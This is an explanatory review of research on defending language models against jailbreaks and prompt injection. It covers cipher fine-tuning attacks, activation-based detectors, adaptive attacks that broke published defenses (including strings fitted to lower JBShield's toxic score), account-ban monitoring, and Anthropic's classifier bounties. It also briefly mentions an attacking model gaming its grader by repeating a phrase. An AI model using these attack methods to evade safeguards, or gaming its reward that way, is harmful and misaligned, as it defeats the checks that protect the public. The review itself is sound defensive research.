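Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. A customer can use harmless-looking data to teach the model a cipher in which it will answer harmful requests. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced CIFR, a benchmark for defenses against such attacks. It reserves some ciphers for testing.

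The researchers fine-tuned many versions of Llama 3.1 70B, including some for ordinary purposes and others that learned a cipher. They trained one probe on activations from several of these versions. The table compares the probe with a Claude model instructed to watch for hidden messages.

| Cipher | Place in the probe's training | Caught by probe | Caught by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character codes (ASCII) | Included | 100% | 100% |
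| Letter substitution, two tables | Included | 100% | 100% |
| Words hidden in verse, first version | Included | 100% | 45.8% |
| Letter substitution, third table | Left out | 96.8% | 100% |
| Words hidden in verse, second version | Left out | 99.3% | 80.7% |
| Keyed Polybius square | Whole family left out | 99.5% | 100% |

OpenAI's moderation filter caught almost no harmful text in any of the ciphers. The probe's error rate rose only slightly, from zero on familiar ciphers to between 0.5% and 3.2% on new ones. The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on the models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, including those fine-tuned on three kinds of task left out of the probe's training.

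These figures are less impressive for two reasons. The Polybius square, the only cipher from a new family, replaces each letter with a fixed pair of symbols, which makes it a close relative of the ASCII cipher. The probe also did better on the Polybius square than on a third table for a substitution cipher it had been trained on, so the family labels are a poor guide to how unfamiliar a cipher was.

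Second, the enciphered test messages were all harmful, so a probe that flagged every enciphered message would have scored 100%. Claude had instructions to reject encrypted messages, which probably explains why it caught all the obvious ciphers and missed many messages hidden in verse. Blocking all ciphers might be acceptable in a fine-tuning service, but the operator of a general chat service would also need to know how often the probe blocked harmless Base64, which CIFR doesn't measure.

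In another experiment, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data improved it greatly, and each additional family improved it somewhat further. Developers may therefore need only a few examples of encoded text to cover many similar encodings. It is unclear whether the probe learned to recognize harm or only the presence of a cipher, because either would produce these results.

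The researchers also removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 directions all separated harmful from harmless texts almost perfectly. This could mean, as the researchers conclude, that the model represents harm in many ways at once. It could also be because the two sets of texts differed in other respects, which would give a probe many directions to choose from. When the researchers pushed the activations along some of these directions, the model answered a harmful request, so at least some of them affect refusal.

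### Detectors that need no jailbreak examples

A detector that learns only what harmless requests look like does not rely on a list of known attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a detector, MTK, which follows a prompt through the layers of the model.

MTK keeps a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. If 40 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, for example, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 41. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts at each layer, and these averages form a sequence across the layers. An anomaly detector trained on sequences from harmless prompts flags those that look unusual. Harmless prompts tend to stay near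 other harmless ones at every layer, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers.

Across ten attacks and four models, MTK rated a random jailbreak as less safe than a random harmless prompt 94% of the time on average. It was fairly steady across attacks, scoring between 91% and 95% on requests translated into Zulu. Some rival detectors were far less consistent. GradSafe scored 89% against one attack on Llama 2 but 1% to 7% against the same attack on the other three models, where it nearly always rated the jailbreak as safer than the harmless prompt.

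None of the ten attacks appeared in MTK's training data, but they may still have influenced its design. Zhang and colleagues tested four reference bank sizes on three of the attacks, and also compared three types of anomaly detector. Both times, they chose the setting with the best score, which favors the attacks used in the comparison. The average was 94% with the chosen bank size and 91% with banks of 1,600 prompts per class.

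MTK scored much lower in a later test. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran it on recorded attacks against Llama 2 7B, many of them from methods that Zhang and colleagues had not used. MTK caught 39.7% of the prompts that had succeeded against the model. Zhang and colleagues had reported 95% for one attack on the same model, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts. The two tests may have used different thresholds, so the gap may overstate the loss. In similar streams, MTK flagged 62.2% of all attack prompts, successful or not, which suggests that it tends to miss the attacks that work, as Karne's monitors did. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, caught about 30% of the successful prompts and about 30% of all attack prompts.

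Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, tried to separate a prompt's goal (what it asks for) from its framing (how it presents the request). They had GPT-4.1 rewrite a set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, sometimes keeping the goal and changing the framing, sometimes the reverse. They trained a small network on pairs of these prompts to turn a language model's activations into two vectors, one for goal and one for framing. Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector. It measures how far a prompt's framing departs from the usual variation among about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags prompts beyond the 95th percentile.

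The better version of FrameShield correctly classified 74% to 94% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 59% to 75% for an earlier detector. Farzam and colleagues argue that it should also work on harmful goals absent from its training data, because it relies only on framing. However, the method only partly separated framing from the goal. On Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal still explained 18%.

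For disguised requests, it matters more whether FrameShield works on new kinds of framing. Its main test cannot measure this, because GPT-4.1 modeled the new framings on those of the original jailbreaks, and the network that produces the framing vector was trained on examples of the same kind. It would be more informative to leave out all fictional framings, for example, during training and then test on stories.

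DoubtProbe, a third detector, uses only the text of the prompt. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed in *DOUBTPROBE* that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal but scatter its parts through the prompt. One language model reduces the request to a structured outline, a second rebuilds the request from the outline, and a third compares the two versions. "Plan a picnic for six people by the lake" should change little in this process. A request whose meaning depends on assembling pieces of code may lose information, and DoubtProbe treats the loss as suspicious. It also separately checks the original prompt for harmful meaning.

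DoubtProbe cut the success rate of attacks disguised as code from 15.2% to 0.1%, and that of a mixed set of published jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%. It blocked about 2% of harmless requests. The weaker result on the mixed set makes sense, because a harmful request in fluent prose can pass through an outline undamaged, and DoubtProbe then depends on the second check. Yin and colleagues did not train their detector on the code attack, but they cite it as one of the examples that motivated their design.

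### How new a held-out attack is

Researchers already have the attacks they hold out, usually from published papers that the people who design defenses may also have read. Some attack types also overlap. Two of the eleven methods in Qian and colleagues' collection use one language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly until another model answers it. Training on one of these and testing on the other is an easy test, and an average over all eleven methods hides how much harder some of the others are.

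The number of families also limits what a perfect result can show. Suppose, generously, that the eleven families were a random sample of everything attackers might invent, and that a defense stopped all of them. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it could still fail against as many as

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%

of all families. With only the three unseen ciphers in CIFR, the figure would be 63%. Testing thousands more prompts from the same families would not reduce it, because it depends on the number of families. Real attackers are also not a random sample, since they keep looking for a form that works.

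### Detectors that age

Splitting attacks by date makes the test more realistic. A developer trains a detector on every attack known up to a given month and tests it on what people send in later months, so researchers don't choose which attacks count as new.

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on jailbreaks newer than their training data in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using ten months of dated conversations between real users and chatbots. Detectors trained only once did worse as newer jailbreaks appeared. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests, a detector that was never updated missed 4% of jailbreaks. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, reduced this to 0.3%.

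Retraining a detector on its own labels works when jailbreaks change gradually. The detector recognizes most of one week's versions, and training on their new features helps it detect the next week's. This method could fail badly against a sudden change. If the detector labels a completely new form of jailbreak as harmless, the next round of training will reinforce the error.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that tests a prompt's effect rather than its appearance. It combines a suspected jailbreak with requests that the model is known to refuse, and checks whether the model now answers them. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector, but it caught some new ones that the detector had missed. It suits reusable jailbreaks, which work with any request, but not a single harmful question translated into Zulu, which has no reusable part to test.

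Even when training and test data are split by date, the test counts only the jailbreaks that somebody eventually recognized. Any that got past the model, the detectors and the people labelling the data would count as harmless conversations.

### Noticing an unfamiliar source

Qian and colleagues developed a method that monitors a series of attack prompts and raises an alarm when no known attack method explains them, so that the developer can apply stricter checks. The method does not judge whether a prompt is harmful. They call an attack method used against a particular model a "source".

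The method starts with the activations that each prompt produces, compressed to 32 numbers or fewer, which form a vector z. For each known source k, it calculates the average vector μ_k and the matrix Σ_k, which describes how prompts from that source usually vary. The distance of a new prompt from the source is

S_k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k).

This is a squared distance that counts a departure for less in directions where the source already varies a great deal.

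A distance means little by itself, so the next step compares it with the distances of n other prompts known to come from the same source, the calibration scores. The result is a conformal p-value:

p_k = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as S_k) ÷ (n + 1).

If two of the 99 calibration scores are at least as extreme as the new prompt's, then p = (1 + 2) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the new prompt came from the same source as the calibration prompts, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. A p-value of 0.03 or less would then occur at most 3% of the time, however the distances are distributed.

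A small p-value against one source is weak evidence that a prompt is unfamiliar. A Base64 prompt should look nothing like role play, so its p-value against role play will be small even though Base64 is familiar. The method therefore raises an alarm only if the prompts are a poor match for every known source.

One prompt can also look odd by chance, so the method combines evidence from several prompts. It converts each p-value to −ln p, which is about 3.5 for p = 0.03 and averages about 1 for prompts that come from the source. For each source, it averages these values over the last ten prompts, then takes the smallest of the averages. It raises an alarm when this smallest average stays above a threshold (2.556 in the main experiment) for three prompts in a row. The table illustrates this with two known sources and made-up averages.

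| Where the last ten prompts came from | Evidence against source A | Evidence against source B | Smallest | Above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | No |
| A new source unlike either | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Yes |
| A new source similar to B | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | No |

Qian and colleagues set the threshold using only known sources. They then left out each of the eleven attack methods in turn, across four models and two sets of harmful requests. Each test series had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unseen method halfway. The ten-prompt detector detected 45.8% of the switches. A second detector, which accumulates evidence over the whole series, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 series that stayed with one known source, and each raised one in under 1% of series that switched between two known sources.

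Qian and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the chance of detection. With K known sources, a window of W prompts and an alarm that needs L crossings in a row, the chance is at least

1 − L × K × exp(−2WΔ² ÷ b²).

Δ is how far the average evidence against the nearest known source exceeds the threshold, and b = ln(n + 1) is the most evidence a single prompt can give. With ten known sources, 99 calibration scores for each and the largest possible Δ, a window of ten prompts guarantees only about a 43% chance of detection, while a window of twenty guarantees 99%. When a new source is close to a known one, Δ is small or negative and the bound guarantees nothing. In the experiments, too, methods farther from their nearest known source were detected more often, with a correlation of 0.98.

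Failing to detect a close variant of a known attack may not matter much if defenses against the known attack also stop the variant. Similar activations do not guarantee that they will, because the detector compares 32 numbers, and those numbers may not reflect the feature that makes the variant succeed.

In a follow-up with thresholds set on short series, the accumulating detector raised false alarms in 14.8% of series of 1,000 prompts from one known source, compared with 1.0% for the ten-prompt detector. The ten-prompt detector discards everything older than twelve prompts, which makes it more prone to errors when a series mixes methods. When a series switched between known methods every five prompts, it raised a false alarm 61% of the time, because no single method matched the whole window. When new and known methods alternated every three prompts, it detected only 8% of the stretches that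 used new methods, although it still raised at least one correct alarm in 61% of the series.

Adding the method to existing filters gave a modest improvement. The ten-prompt detector raised the share of successful attacks that MTK caught from 39.7% to 47.1%, and the accumulating detector raised it to 49.7%. For every 100 additional prompts sent for stricter review, seven or eight more attacks were stopped. These figures come from recordings of one model and assume the stricter review always works.

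The greatest practical difficulty is that these experiments used only attack prompts. Harmless prompts do not come from a known attack source either, so the detector could flag them constantly in ordinary traffic. A developer would first have to pick out suspicious prompts, probably by account, and harmful requests in a form that looked completely harmless would never reach the detector.

### Repair after a first sighting

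*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a single example of a new attack can help a defense. The researchers had a language model write many variations on each observed jailbreak and used them to train defenses. Of the five defenses tested, an input classifier fine-tuned on these variations worked best.

After one example of each attack strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of new variants by a factor of more than 15. A 60% success rate, for example, would fall below 0.25% for attacks of the same kind and below 4% for new variants.

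This was a better result than Liang and colleagues had with 500 examples of their code attack, but they fine-tuned the model itself, while Peng and colleagues trained a separate classifier. A classifier is also easier to update, since the developer can replace it without retraining the main model.

The unseen variants in *Rapid Response* came from strategies for which the defense already had one example, so the 15-fold reduction in attack success does not apply to an entirely new strategy. The approach also cannot prevent harm done before a strategy is first detected, so it works best when an attacker needs many successful answers over several weeks and least well when one complete answer is enough.

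## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defense

Held-out attacks are new to the defense, but they were not designed to beat it. Real attackers can study a safeguard's responses and revise their attempts. They often know roughly how it works, because researchers publish their designs and companies describe theirs in outline. Security engineers therefore ask whether a system would withstand an attacker who knows everything about it except its secret keys. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this standard for military ciphers in 1883. An army can quickly replace a leaked key, but a cipher that depends on a secret method is no longer secure once the enemy captures a manual describing it.

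### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

A defense that stops standard attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses meant to protect image classifiers from altered pictures, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. An attacker with access to a classifier's internals can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, and follow it step by step towards a mistake. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless, for example by altering each picture at random, so the standard attack could no longer find the mistakes the classifiers still made. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that worked around the missing gradient and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The best of the other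 two, a form of adversarial training, still labelled 47% of altered pictures correctly.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen of the recent defenses they examined. The designers had often tested their defense with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defense. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing could not be automated. The designers of twelve defenses accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

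### Twelve defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that research on language models had forgotten these lessons. Most papers tested a defense on a list of old jailbreaks, or with a general-purpose search that nobody had fitted to it. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve defenses of four kinds:

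- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt, such as markers around trusted passages or a second copy of the user's instruction.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker is unlikely to know, such as a hidden test task.

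Only RPO and circuit breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten defenses were tested against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for a user. Defenses against the two attacks use much the same techniques, so the prompt injection results are relevant to jailbreaks, but only as indirect evidence.

The attackers used four kinds of search. Each repeatedly proposes a text, scores the system's reaction, and keeps and revises the most promising attempts. The first follows the model's gradient. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model varies the best attempts so far. In the fourth, people do the searching. The reinforcement-learning attacker also received the methods section of each defense's paper,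 so a language model did some of the tailoring of attacks to defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do.

Most of the twelve papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The success rate was 98% against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. For MetaSecAlign, it rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The table shows results for seven defenses on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

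| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
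| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack, but the search succeeded against them 71% and 89% of the time, respectively. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, so a score of zero on that model is not evidence that the defense works. GPT-5 Mini also resisted the search better, and Spotlighting and PIGuard each seem to have protected it somewhat further. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search budget to overcome this resistance too, but they did not test one.

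### Why the defenses failed

Defenses that added text to the prompt or retrained the model did worst. Nasr and colleagues found that adding text did not measurably change which kinds of attack worked. Retraining taught the models to resist the examples they had seen and little else. Circuit breakers had stopped most of Liang and colleagues' unfinished programs, but that attack was designed for other targets, and the result did not predict how circuit breakers would do against an attack designed for them. In image recognition, adversarial training gave real protection only when developers generated fresh attacks against the model throughout its training, and then only against the kinds of attack they generated.

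PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. Protect AI's filter did the same and stopped far fewer attacks. Many successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter cannot block them without also blocking real notes. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without using information about this design, by finding texts that took effect only in the real run. When it used full information about the design, it succeeded 95% of the time.

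Without human guidance, the search tried Base64, other languages, poems and data formats, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. The defenses therefore failed against new wordings and combinations of known ideas, which makes their failure worse. It also means that a defense could withstand such a search and still fail against a form of request that nobody has thought of.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses that set an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because most of their attacks could not have worked against such defenses. These designs suit only some tasks, and they offer little help against jailbreaks, where the harmful instruction comes from the user.

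### The human contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes on 40 prompt-injection challenges, and at least one person beat each challenge. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the evolutionary search on 29 of the scenarios. The contestants as a group succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This comparison favors the contestants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

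Success rates per submission were much lower. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. MELON failed by the study's main measure because at least one person got through, but it still forced people to make many more attempts. These rates are rough. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because different people tried the two versions or had learned from earlier attempts.

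### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, carried out a full cycle of attack and repair on one detector. JBShield, which another team published in 2025, reads a model's activations at the last token of the prompt and computes two scores. The toxic score measures how far the activations extend in the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The jailbreak score does the same for the direction that separates a known type of jailbreak from plain harmful requests. JBShield raises an alarm only if

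toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂,

where T₁ and T₂ are thresholds. Its designers had tested it against an adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B and reported a success rate of zero, but they did not describe that attack in detail.

Derya and Sunar tested JBShield with attacks in which a program examines the model's internals to choose a string of characters to add to a request. When the program searched only for strings that weaken the model's refusal, JBShield caught nearly all the attacks and 6.1% succeeded. When it searched for strings that also lower the toxic score, 53.4% succeeded. That is 47 of the 100 requests tried, because the program found a usable string for only 88. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold every time, but the toxic score did not, and JBShield flags a request only when both are above their thresholds. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples did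 not help.

An obvious fix would be to raise an alarm when either score is high. This might be harder to evade, because pushing one score down tended to push the other up in these experiments. But the program stopped as soon as JBShield no longer raised an alarm, so nobody knows whether it could have lowered both scores. The new rule would probably also cause more false alarms.

Derya and Sunar instead built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It uses the refusal direction, which Ifebi and colleagues also measured, but at three layers of the model and at each of the last five tokens. This gives fifteen numbers,

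F(l, p) = cos(r_l, h_l,p),

where r_l is the refusal direction at layer l and h_l,p is the activation vector at that layer for token p. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. RTV then calculates how far these fifteen numbers lie from those of typical harmless prompts (d₊) and typical harmful ones (d₋), using the same kind of distance as Qian and colleagues. Its score is the smaller of the two:

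M = min(d₊, d₋).

A high score means the prompt resembles neither harmless nor harmful requests. A plain harmful request gets a low score because it resembles other harmful requests, and RTV leaves it for the model to refuse. The median score was 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts, and 7.1 for attacks that had beaten JBShield. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 of each type.

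The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught. There were 50 prompts of each type and 164 in the last row.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Added character strings, standard method | 98% | 88% |
| Fluent rewriting by another model | 77% | 58% |
| Strings fitted to JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

RTV's perfect scores on Base64 and Zulu are encouraging, since it had seen neither. But Derya and Sunar measured false alarms only on ordinary English instructions, 7% of which RTV flagged. RTV might rate a harmless question in Zulu as just as unusual as a harmful one.

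Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The program could still get past the model's refusal about 95% of the time, but it could rarely also make the fifteen numbers look harmless. Their explanation is that suppressing refusal pushes the activations away from the pattern RTV uses to recognize a harmless prompt.

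The 7% is probably not the worst case. Most attempts ran to the 600-step limit, and every adaptive attack used added strings. RTV missed 42% of prompts that another model had rewritten in fluent prose without tailoring them to RTV, although some of those prompts might not have produced a harmful answer. RTV's designers also chose the attacks on it, as JBShield's designers had, and all the experiments used one model.

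### What a failed attack shows

A single working attack proves that a defense has a weakness, but automatic scoring can count an attack as successful when it wasn't. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to earn high scores just by repeating a phrase, which showed no weakness in the defense. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

A failed attack is much harder to interpret. The defense may be strong, or the attack may be weak, poorly suited to the defense or given too little time. Athalye and colleagues suggested ways to detect a faulty attack. One is to remove the limit on how much it can change an image. The attack should then always succeed, and if it doesn't, its failures under normal limits are little evidence of a strong defense. For language models, a similar check is to run the attack with the defense switched off.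 In that check, the evolutionary search succeeded every time on Gemini, and the attack on RTV usually got past the model's own refusal. Passing these checks shows that an attack works, but doesn't rule out a better one.

### Whether attackers are really unlimited

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computing power. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on image classifiers, objects that such tests let attackers send unlimited queries that the defender can see. Testing a login page with unlimited password guesses would make little sense, because the page locks the account after a few. In the study, monitors that remembered the last 50 queries easily caught the standard attacks.

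Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how many resources it takes to break. They accept that a defense can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but not if a cluster of processors can do so in a day.

Successful searches typically needed 13 to 46 queries against Gemini, depending on the defense, and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini. An ordinary user could send that many in an afternoon. A fair objection is that the search could see the filters' confidence scores, which real services usually hide. However, the human contestants beat every challenge without those scores.

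The objection carries more weight for the best-protected commercial systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. A test that records only whether a system was broken would miss this 42-fold improvement. The effort required can also limit testing. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their first audit partly because they are often complex and expensive.

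### Query limits, monitoring and bans

Automated search against a live system can succeed where fixed attacks fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* demonstrated this on classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The queries cost only a few hundred dollars, so price would not deter many attackers. But the classifiers flagged a great many of the attempts, and the institute's accounts were exempt from bans. The institute notes that repeated flags would probably get a normal OpenAI account banned.

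Suppose a service allows 1,000 requests a day and bans an account after 20 flags. An attacker who needed 660,000 queries to beat the classifier would take almost two years with one account. If the classifier flagged half the queries, each account would last about 40 queries, and the attacker would need 16,500 accounts. At the same flag rate, an attacker who needed 110 queries would need only three accounts. Account limits therefore add little protection unless the classifier is already hard to beat.

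*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this kind of monitoring for image classifiers. The service records each account's queries, looks for a sequence that resembles an attack, and cancels the account before the attack succeeds. Because it does not have to decide whether any single query is harmful, it could detect an attacker searching for a completely new form of request. The UK institute recommends similar monitors for chat services to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

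This kind of monitoring cannot detect an attack prepared offline, for instance on a downloaded model. It also does not stop people who use a finished universal jailbreak, since they do not need to search and may send only a few requests. False alarms are also a problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which resemble one another as closely as the steps of an attack do. A programmer who keeps adjusting the same prompt could look suspicious for the same reason.

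Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests checking users' identity or payment details, which makes throwaway accounts harder to obtain. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking some users for proof of identity. *Our commitment to community safety* says OpenAI's rules forbid attempts to get around safeguards.

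Companies already ban accounts on a large scale. Anthropic banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, for violations of all kinds. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and the company reversed 42,000 of those, about one in ten. The figures do not show how many bans were for jailbreaks, or how many wrongly banned users never appealed.

Bans complicate testing, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time attacking. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring the time spent attacking separately from the time lost to bans. In the main test, testers see when they would have been banned but can continue. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the testers' total for each ban. If a tester works for 30 hours and incurs 12 bans, and a new account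 takes 5 hours to get, the total is 90 hours. The developer then estimates how many potential attackers would persist for that long and how much harm they could do.

This turns a test that every system fails into an estimate of risk, which is more useful for deciding whether to release a model. The estimate relies on Clymer and colleagues' assumptions that the testers are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, and that the developer keeps testing after release. If one person finds a quick method and publishes it, the time needed could fall from 90 hours to a few minutes for everyone else, until the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

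## Long red-teaming of layered defenses

A developer can estimate how much effort it takes to break a safeguard by paying skilled people to attack it for weeks. Anthropic has done this several times with its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are the best documented layered defense. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version.

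### Training the 2025 classifiers

The work starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new training data from it.

A model with no safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues then create more examples by translating or paraphrasing these, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining such changes. They also have a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. This gives the classifiers some of the broad coverage that Wei and colleagues say safety training lacked. Adding more kinds of alteration generally improved detection, but someone had to list each kind.

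The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to classify the whole prompt and to block attempts to set up a code with the model it protects. It can therefore block an invented cipher when the user explains it, without decoding the enciphered text, but it will also block some people who only want to play with codes.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer midway if the score passes a threshold. Training it is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, while a harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. Let z_t be the raw score after token t, and let σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The prediction during training is

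p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × (highest σ(z) so far),

where ω rises gradually from 0 to 1. The highest value so far suits the task, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Using it from the start can make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects what the classifier learns.

### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, and 183 actively participated. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants knew the system's design and, for most of the program, could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. An automatic grader scored each answer against a checklist based on an unguarded model's answers, and passed those that scored at least half as well as that model's.

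Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may be too high. Nine of the 113 reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions, and none had answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report met that standard on more than five questions.

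The prototype was far too strict for real use, since it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The best reports also mostly exploited the grader, so the bounty tested the grader as much as the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained answers so long that they matched the checklist.

One report appeared to contain answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software fault that released up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report because the classifier had worked, but a real attacker would still have benefited from the extra tokens.

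They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need help with most of them. In their example, an attacker gets a detailed answer to each step 60% of the time. If the project needed ten such answers, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The calculation treats the steps as independent, and a real attacker could fill some gaps from textbooks.

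### A deployable version and a public challenge

For the next version, Sharma and colleagues built the classifiers from a smaller model and greatly lengthened the list of permitted content. On automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and its refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals is about 19 in 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance.

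The test set included 5,681 attempts that used techniques not used to alter the training data, which applies the held-out design to a commercial safeguard. However, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, which was apparently this same test set, so the 4.4% figure probably makes the classifiers look somewhat better than they are.

Anthropic then ran a public test from February 3 to 10, 2025, in which people tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, partly because the attacker had to supply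 parts of one answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the other two winners used several jailbreaks each. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. Successful strategies included using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier, and replacing alarming words with innocent ones.

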